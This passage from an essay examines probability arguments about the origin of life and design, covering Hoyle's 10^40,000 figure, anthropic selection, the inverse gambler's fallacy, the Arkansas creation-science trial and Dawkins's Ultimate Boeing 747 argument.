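By the same formula, forming a particular chain of 45 units, the length of the ribozyme QT45, would require about 10^50 stars. The results depend strongly on the assumed chemistry. If a fifth of the chains survive each round and can keep growing for five rounds, Totani expects a working chain of 42 units to form somewhere in the observable universe.

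Even with 10^100 stars and 10^33 attempts around each, Hoyle's chance of 10^−40,000 would rise only to 10^−39,867. Inflation would have had to last about 500 times the minimum to produce enough stars to make success likely.

### Koonin's infinite universe

Koonin removes the limit on trials by relying on eternal inflation, a theory in which inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions, each of which looks infinite from the inside. A region the size of our observable universe can have only a finite number of distinguishable histories. Koonin argues that in an infinite universe, every history the laws of physics allow therefore happens infinitely many times.

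He uses this to suggest that chance alone might have produced much more than a single self-copying molecule. He proposes that the first system able to evolve could both copy RNA and translate it into protein. He estimates that it needed at least 1,800 letters of RNA: 1,000 for a primitive ribosome (the machine that builds proteins), 300 for the molecules that bring amino acids to it, and 500 to encode a copying enzyme. There are about 10^1,080 sequences of that length, so even 10^61 attempts in the observable universe would have a chance below 10^−1,018 of finding a particular one. The same number of attempts would be enough to find a particular sequence of about 102 letters. Totani's limit is 32 letters because in his model long chains are much harder to make than short ones, while Koonin assumes they form equally easily.

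The journal printed the referees' reports with the paper. Eric Bapteste asked why copying and translation had to appear together, since translation could have evolved by natural selection once something was copying itself. David Krakauer objected that an infinite universe accounts for everything equally well. He argued that chance would produce an eye somewhere, or the entire history of life in a single step, so no discovery could prove the idea wrong. Sergei Maslov and Itai Yanai were more favourable, although Maslov hoped for an explanation that did not depend on selection by observers.

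Koonin answered that either of two discoveries would refute his specific proposal: an evolutionary route from self-copying RNA to translation, or independent life elsewhere in the observable universe. He also argued that life needing less luck before natural selection took over should vastly outnumber life needing more, so observers should expect to descend from the simplest system that could evolve. This addresses part of Krakauer's objection but weakens Koonin's proposal. If a self-copying RNA of a few dozen letters can work without a chemist's help, it is a far better candidate for that simplest system than one of 1,800 letters.

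### What life's early start can show

Brandon Carter, the physicist who introduced the anthropic principle, argued in 1983 that we can't infer how easily life begins from its existence on Earth, because we would observe life here whether it begins easily or rarely. But we also know that life began early in the planet's history. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from this that the chance of life on a suitable planet is probably above 13 per cent. Brewer found the evidence far from conclusive and thought that life might still have begun only once in the universe.

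The selection effect also applies to the date when life began. If evolution usually takes about four billion years to produce intelligent observers, and a planet like ours stays habitable for five or six billion, life must begin in the first one or two billion years for observers to evolve. Suppose life begins at a constant rate λ, and only a start within the first T years leaves time for observers. For planets with observers, the probability density of a start at time t is λe^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λT)). As λ approaches zero, this approaches 1/T, so every date in the window becomes equally likely. Even if life is extremely rare, it would have started in the first tenth of the window on about a tenth of the planets with observers. An early date therefore counts only modestly against the view that life is extremely rare.

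Spiegel and Turner reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011). They found that the result depends mostly on the prior, the probability one assigns to abiogenesis before looking at the evidence. Life's early appearance on Earth supports the view that life is common, but it is also compatible with an arbitrarily low chance of abiogenesis.

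David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, tried to measure the support without relying on a particular prior. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), he compared a world where life usually starts quickly with one where it usually starts slowly, relative to the Earth's habitable lifetime. The odds favoured a quick start by at least three to one based on microfossils 3.7 billion years old, and by nine to one based on more disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) used a newer estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago, which raised the odds to about thirteen to one. The conventional threshold for strong evidence is ten to one.

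The odds measure how far the evidence should move someone's opinion. A person who first thinks slow abiogenesis is a million times more probable than fast should still think it about 77,000 times more probable after seeing the evidence, and the opinion of someone who believes Hoyle's number would hardly change. The result also depends on the date of the common ancestor, and it applies only to planets with conditions like the Earth's, which Kipping notes may be rare.

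Researchers still disagree about how to handle the selection effect. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) contrasts a calculation that lets life start at any time up to the present with Kipping's 2020 method, in which the window for life to start may end at a different time. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tries to remove the effect by treating life on Earth as "old evidence", whose probability we should assess from a standpoint before life began. From that standpoint, the young Earth was a typical planet of its kind, and what happened here is a fair guide to the others. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) traces this argument to Whitmire. Its weakness is that nobody picked the Earth at random from among young planets. We study the Earth because we live here, and assessing the probability from an earlier standpoint doesn't change that.

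Spiegel and Turner say that one case of life unrelated to ours, even on Earth, would be far stronger evidence than an early date for the origin of our own. Totani says such a discovery would show that some unknown process makes long RNA chains much faster than random growth does.

### From enzymes to the carbon nucleus

Hoyle also applied his argument to physics, where the number of trials is much harder to establish. Stars make carbon when two helium nuclei join to form beryllium and a third arrives before the beryllium breaks up, which it does almost at once. In 1953 Hoyle realised that stars could make much carbon only if the carbon nucleus had an energy level in the right place, and experimenters at Caltech then found it at about 7.65 million electronvolts (MeV). Oxygen has a level at 7.12 MeV. If it were slightly higher, it would help turn most of the new carbon into oxygen. In his 1981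 essay, Hoyle wrote that anyone who wanted stars to make carbon and oxygen in roughly equal amounts would have to fix these two levels about where they are. He concluded that a superintellect had "monkeyed with physics", as well as with chemistry and biology.

This is an early example of fine-tuning, the claim that life would be impossible if certain physical constants or nuclear properties differed slightly. In a 1982 version of the essay, which Ćirković quotes, Hoyle also puts the chance of finding an atom as useful as carbon through blind forces at less than one in 10^40,000, the number that came from counting amino acid sequences. But there is no similar set of possible carbon atoms to count, and nobody knows what range of values the constants could have taken or how probable each value was.

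Dawkins's reply does not carry over to physical constants either, because cumulative selection needs heredity and constants have no offspring. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that universes do reproduce, with each black hole giving rise to a new universe with slightly different constants. Universes that make many black holes would then become the most common. This would be cumulative selection for black holes, and it would favor life only if the constants that produce many black holes also happened to suit life.

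The more common proposal combines many universes with an observation selection effect. If the constants vary between universes, and there are enough universes, some will suit life, and observers will find themselves in one of those. Hoyle considered something similar in his 1994 memoir, as quoted by Ćirković. He asked whether the laws of physics might vary from place to place, with life existing only where the nuclear details were favourable, which would remove "the need for arbitrary coincidences".

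### The inverse gambler's fallacy

The philosopher Ian Hacking objected to this kind of reasoning in 1987. He imagined a gambler who walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that they must have been rolling for a long time. Rolling 36 times does give a 64 per cent chance of at least one double six, but the gambler saw one particular roll, and its chance was one in 36 however many rolls came before it. The gambler commits the inverse gambler's fallacy, Hacking's name for inferring from one unlikely outcome that there were many other trials. Hacking aimed his objection at the idea that universes follow one another in a long series. He exempted theories in which all possible universes exist together, because they make the existence of ours certain.

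John Leslie replied in 1988 that Hacking had left out the selection effect. Hacking's gambler would have seen whatever the dice showed, but nobody can see a universe without observers. A closer comparison would be a gambler who waits outside and is let in by the doorman only after a double six. The gambler is more likely to get in if there are many rolls, so being let in is some reason to believe there were many.

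Roger White argued in 2000 that this is still not enough, and that Hacking's exemption fails too. White imagines sleepers who each have a partner who rolls a pair of dice once. If a sleeper wakes only when her own partner rolls a double six, she learns nothing from waking about how many other sleepers there are. She would learn something only if any partner's double six could have woken her. White thinks our position is like the first case. Other universes make it more likely that *some* universe suits life, but we know that *this* one does, and other universes don't make that more likely.

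In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Nick Bostrom replied that "this universe" just means the one we are in. Had observers arisen in a different universe, they would have called that one "this universe" and marvelled at its constants. On his view, the relevant evidence is that observers exist and see a universe that suits life, and this is more probable if there are many universes. The underlying disagreement between White and Bostrom is about whether we could have found ourselves in another universe. If we could not, White's sleepers are the right comparison, and if we could, Leslie's reply holds.

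The fallacy does not affect the use of other planets in the argument about abiogenesis, because astronomers have found thousands of them and nobody infers their existence from the fact that life began here. Totani's 10^100 stars are less certain, since no telescope can see them, but the evidence for inflation comes from the uniformity of the universe and patterns in the microwave background, and would be just as strong if life were easy to make. Those stars would also have the same physical laws as ours, whereas universes with different constants require the further assumption that the constants vary. Fine-tuning is often part of the case for believing in such universes, and Hacking's objection applies to that reasoning. Hoyle came close to the same mistake with life itself. According to Ćirković, he argued from the improbability of the first cell that the universe must be much older than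 the Hubble time. By itself, that argument infers many more trials from one unlikely outcome, although Hoyle also had astronomical reasons for preferring an older universe.

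## Whether improbability points to a designer

The last step of Hoyle's argument, from the improbability of life by chance to an intelligence behind it, came before a federal court within weeks of his 1981 essay. That March, the governor of Arkansas had signed Act 590, which required public schools to give "balanced treatment" to creation science and evolution. Opponents sued, and the state called Wickramasinghe as an expert witness to defend the Act.

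### The Arkansas trial

Wickramasinghe was there to defend the Act, but he accepted only one of the six claims by which it defined creation science, that mutation and natural selection cannot account for all living things. The McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project's *Oral Deposition of Dr. Wickramasinghe* (1981) is the transcript of his answers to the other side's lawyer on the evening of 15 December. He said no rational scientist could think the Earth only a million years old. Asked whether there was any positive evidence for his natural creator, he said no, and explained that one arrives at it by eliminating the other possibilities. The only other possibility he could name was random shuffling, perhaps over a far longer time than cosmologists allow.

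In his prepared statement for the court, Wickramasinghe said that odds of one in 10^40,000 pose a serious dilemma "for the whole of evolutionary science". But the number applies only to the origin of the first life. His separate argument against evolution compared it to copying the first page of Genesis billions of times and expecting the copying errors to produce the rest of the Bible. Like the tornado, this comparison leaves out selection.

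Judge William Overton of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas struck down the Act in January 1982. In his opinion in *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education* (1982), he allowed that the figures might be impressive evidence against chance chemistry, but he thought it took "a leap of faith" to get from them to a sudden creation, a worldwide flood and a young Earth. The state had assumed that there were only two explanations, so evidence against one supported the other. Overton pointed out that the state's own witness had proposed a third, in which comets seeded the Earth with life. He added that scientists do not count the origin of life as part of the theory of evolution, which assumes that life already exists.

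Overton's third explanation accounts only for life on Earth, since life in the comets must also have begun somehow. A better candidate is chemistry that builds up to life in stages, which Wickramasinghe had dismissed in his deposition for lack of evidence.

### From the first life to all of evolution

Creationists and supporters of intelligent design, the view that some features of nature are best explained by an intelligent cause, used both Hoyle's probability figure and his Boeing 747 comparison. According to Korthof's survey, Michael Denton used the argument from 2,000 enzymes in 1986, and William Dembski, later the movement's leading writer on probability, approvingly quoted the figure of 10^40,000 in 1994 as the odds against a single cell. Others preferred Hoyle's remark about a superintellect, which the biochemist Michael Behe called the argument for design "in a nutshell" in 1999 and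 the philosopher Stephen Meyer discussed in a 2021 talk reported by Mind Matters (2022). A Jehovah's Witnesses text in the Watchtower Online Library cites Hoyle as support for a creator, but adds that he did not mean the God of the Bible.

As the argument spread, people often applied it to evolution in general rather than to the origin of life. Korthof quotes the biologist Rudolf Raff on a creationist tract in which sunlight on a pile of scrap metal never assembles a jet airliner, supposedly proving that evolution is impossible. Some defenders of evolution also changed the subject. The ecologist John Kricher wrote in 2009 that Hoyle was talking about the evolution of complex life "by natural selection". In a textbook of the same year, Robert Boyd and Joan Silk applied the comparison to the chance that a complete human eye would arise in a single trial. Cumulative selection is an answer to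 the argument about eyes, but not to the one about the first replicator.

### What a small probability can show

Life can be very unlikely to arise by chance and still may have arisen that way. A thorough shuffle produces any particular order of 52 cards with a probability of about one in 8 × 10^67. Someone who finds the cards in one such order has no reason to doubt that the deck was shuffled if no other explanation makes that order more likely. An order sorted by suit and number is just as improbable given a shuffle, but it would be expected if the deck were new or someone had sorted it.

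Bayes's rule makes the comparison exact. For two hypotheses A and B,

P(A | life) / P(B | life) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(life | A) / P(life | B)]

where P(A | life) is the probability of A given that life exists. The first ratio on the right compares how probable the hypotheses were beforehand. The second compares their likelihoods, meaning how probable each makes the evidence.

Suppose someone starts out 98 per cent sure that life came from a single random assembly, and gives 1 per cent each to stepwise chemistry and design. Hoyle's number is the likelihood of the first hypothesis. If stepwise chemistry gives life a chance of one in a thousand, the odds in its favour against single random assembly go from 1 to 98 beforehand to about 10^39,995 to 1 afterwards. Random assembly is finished, and the other two hypotheses divide its share according to likelihoods that Hoyle never calculated:

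| Chance of life given stepwise chemistry | Chance of life given design | Stepwise chemistry afterwards | Design afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These likelihoods are invented, but the table would look the same if the odds against random assembly were only one in 10^20. Once random assembly is ruled out, longer odds against it add no support for design. To use Hoyle's number against stepwise chemistry, a design theorist has to show that chemistry could produce life only by random assembly, which is the premise in dispute.

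### Sober's objection

The philosopher Elliott Sober prefers to compare only the likelihoods because, as *Critical Notice*, a review of his work, explains, the starting probabilities often can't be chosen without being arbitrary. In a passage quoted in *The “Achilles' Heel” of the Design Argument?* (2006), on the blog Exile from Groggs, Sober grants that life may be very improbable given chance. But he thinks we can't say whether it is any more probable given design without assumptions about what the designer would want and be able to do. Hoyle's enzymes would be almost certain to appear if the designer wanted carbon-based life and knew the right sequences, but very unlikely if the designer had no interest in life or could make stars but not proteins.

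Writing the missing assumptions into the hypothesis doesn't help, because this moves the improbability into the starting probability of the hypothesis. "A designer who wanted exactly these 2,000 enzymes" has a likelihood close to one given the enzymes, but so does "an unknown law of chemistry that produces exactly these 2,000 enzymes", and either way the starting probability is lower.

Inferring design works well when there is independent evidence about the designer. One of Dembski's examples is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who was supposed to draw lots for the order of names on ballots. Democrats came first in 40 of his 41 draws. The chance of fair draws favouring them that heavily is about 1 in 50 billion. Cheating explains the result better because a party official would clearly gain from it and could easily have done it.

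Sober holds critics of design to the same standard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that no intelligent designer would have put the eye's nerve fibres in front of its light-sensitive cells, where they cause a blind spot. According to the teaching notes *Elliott Sober (2007)*, Sober replies that this argument treats creationism as testable, which he doubts. Dennett's argument also relies on a view of what a designer would want.

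Dembski answered Sober in *Another Way to Detect Design?* (Metanexus), arguing that likelihood analyses of this sort become "exercises in rank subjectivism". He objects that a claim such as "living things are the product of intelligent design" does not fix any definite probabilities, so the analyst has to make them up. He instead infers design, without assigning it a likelihood, when an event is too improbable to attribute to chance and also matches a pattern that can be described independently of the event. He sets the limit for chance at one in 10^150.

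The complaint is reasonable, but it supports Sober's argument. If we don't know how probable design makes life, we can't say that design makes it more probable than chemistry does. Dembski's method also requires ruling out every relevant unguided process before inferring design, including any that chemists haven't thought of yet. Hoyle's number rules out only one.

Another answer is that people recognise manufactured things without knowing who made them or why. In his deposition, Wickramasinghe imagined a visitor from space who sees the tape recorder on the table and reasonably concludes that somebody built it. But the visitor can see the people sitting around the table. Similarly, archaeologists who dig up an object of unknown purpose know that people lived there, what materials they used and what marks their tools left. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a designer of the first cell.

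### The Ultimate Boeing 747

Dawkins turned Hoyle's comparison against design in *The God Delusion* (2006), with an argument he called the Ultimate Boeing 747 gambit. His idea is that a designer able to plan life would have to be at least as improbable as life itself. Wielenberg (2009), in *Dawkins's Gambit, Hume's Aroma, and God's Simplicity*, sets the argument out in steps, which in simpler words are:

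1. If God exists, he designed all the complex things in nature, and nothing outside him explains his existence.
2. Whatever designed those things is at least as complex as they are.
3. So God, if he exists, is at least that complex and has no outside explanation.
4. It is very improbable that anything so complex exists without an outside explanation.
5. So it is very improbable that God exists.

Dawkins supports the second step by saying that a God who keeps track of every particle in the universe cannot be simple. The fourth step relies on the reasoning behind the junkyard tornado. Dawkins assumes that a complex thing must have come together by luck, all at once, if nothing outside it explains it. Gagnon (2013), in *An Improbable God Between Simplicity and Complexity*, questions whether Dawkins is entitled to make claims about the designer's complexity.

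Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, rejects both steps. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins had defined a complex thing as one whose parts are arranged in a way that is unlikely to have arisen by chance. Plantinga replies that God is a spirit and has no parts, so by that definition God is not complex. He also says that, according to traditional belief, God exists necessarily, so he could not have failed to exist. A necessary being has a probability of one, and it did not come together by luck because it never came into existence.

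Richard Swinburne, another Christian philosopher, argues that God is the simplest kind of person there could be. God's power and knowledge have no limits, and Swinburne thinks an unlimited quantity is simpler than a particular finite one, because we would have to ask why the finite one stops where it does. God is also perfectly free, so he has no built-in instructions for how to act. Dawkins attacked this view in a newspaper review in 1996 and returned to it after a debate with Swinburne in June 2023, as Why Evolution Is True's *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023) reports.

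Wielenberg thinks Dawkins's argument fails against the God most believers have in mind, but that the replies to it are open to objections from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). If something complex can exist necessarily, the universe itself might be that thing, and a universe alone is a simpler hypothesis than a universe and a God. We can imagine either the universe or God not existing, so we can't use imagination to settle which of them is necessary.

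A God with no complexity, such as Thomas Aquinas described, avoids this objection but faces another. One of Hume's characters says that a mind without distinct or successive thoughts "is no mind at all". Even if such a mind is possible, Wielenberg doubts that something so hard to understand explains much. Saying that God's mind is simple and only his ideas are complex does not help either. An all-knowing God has ideas of all the real numbers, so if he exists necessarily, something complex does too, and the universe is again a candidate for necessary existence.

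Swinburne's claim could survive these objections, since he means that the hypothesis is simple, and that claim does not need Aquinas's doctrine. But simplicity is a reason to give a hypothesis a higher starting probability. Sober asks how probable the hypothesis makes life, and to answer him, Swinburne would still have to say what God is likely to want.

### Where Hoyle's designer came from

Hoyle cannot use these replies, because his designer was part of nature. A 1984 Kirkus review of *The Intelligent Universe* describes an intelligence within the universe "as opposed to above or outside" it. Wielenberg allows that Dawkins's argument may work against a physical designer that could have failed to exist. He quotes Thomas Nagel, a critic of *The God Delusion*, who agrees that a natural being with "a super-body and a super-brain" would need explaining as much as life does.

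Hoyle saw the difficulty. In a passage of the book that Science Frontiers' *An Even Larger Ocean Of Life* (1984) reproduces, he asks where the knowledge of enzymes came from. His answer is an earlier creature that was not made of carbon compounds and lived in an environment that no longer exists. He believed that the properties of particles and atoms slowly change, so any intelligent species must eventually move its knowledge into a new material. In his view, carbon-based life was one such move, and our descendants will have to make another.

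The figure of 10^40,000 was calculated for chains of amino acids, so it does not apply to this creature. Hoyle could therefore say without contradiction that the creature arose by itself. But he would then be admitting that blind forces can produce an intelligence, and he gave no calculation to show that the creature's chemistry was easier to start than ours. If an earlier designer made the creature, the same question arises about that designer. In *Evolution from Space*, Hoyle drew the series of designers as a row of question marks leading down to man, with God at the far end as a limit the series never reaches. In an eternal universe the series would need no first member. Each designer would have a predecessor to explain it, although philosophers disagree about whether that would explain why there are any designers at all.

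*The Intelligent Universe* also proposes an ultimate source of information, located in the future. Prisco (2016) explains the proposed mechanism in *A for Almighty*. The equations of electromagnetism have solutions in which waves travel backwards in time, which physicists usually discard. Hoyle thought that living things use such waves to pick up information from an intelligence in the infinitely distant future. The intelligence could not exist at any particular date, because it would then depend on signals from its own future. Prisco suggests that it grows out of life in the universe and reaches back to create the conditions for itself. On that reading, life and the intelligence depend on each other. Hoyle gave no odds for such a loop to compare with one in 10^40,000, and nobody has detected a signal from the future.

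Dawkins had no objection in principle to a superintelligence within nature. In an afterword to Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, which Prisco quotes, he says that whether such a being would count as a god depends on "its provenance", and that advanced aliens would presumably have evolved gradually, as we did. The Boeing 747 argument does not rule out such a designer, because evolution would explain its complexity. But evolution in the designer's own world would have had to start from a first replicator, which the designer could not have made because it had not yet evolved.
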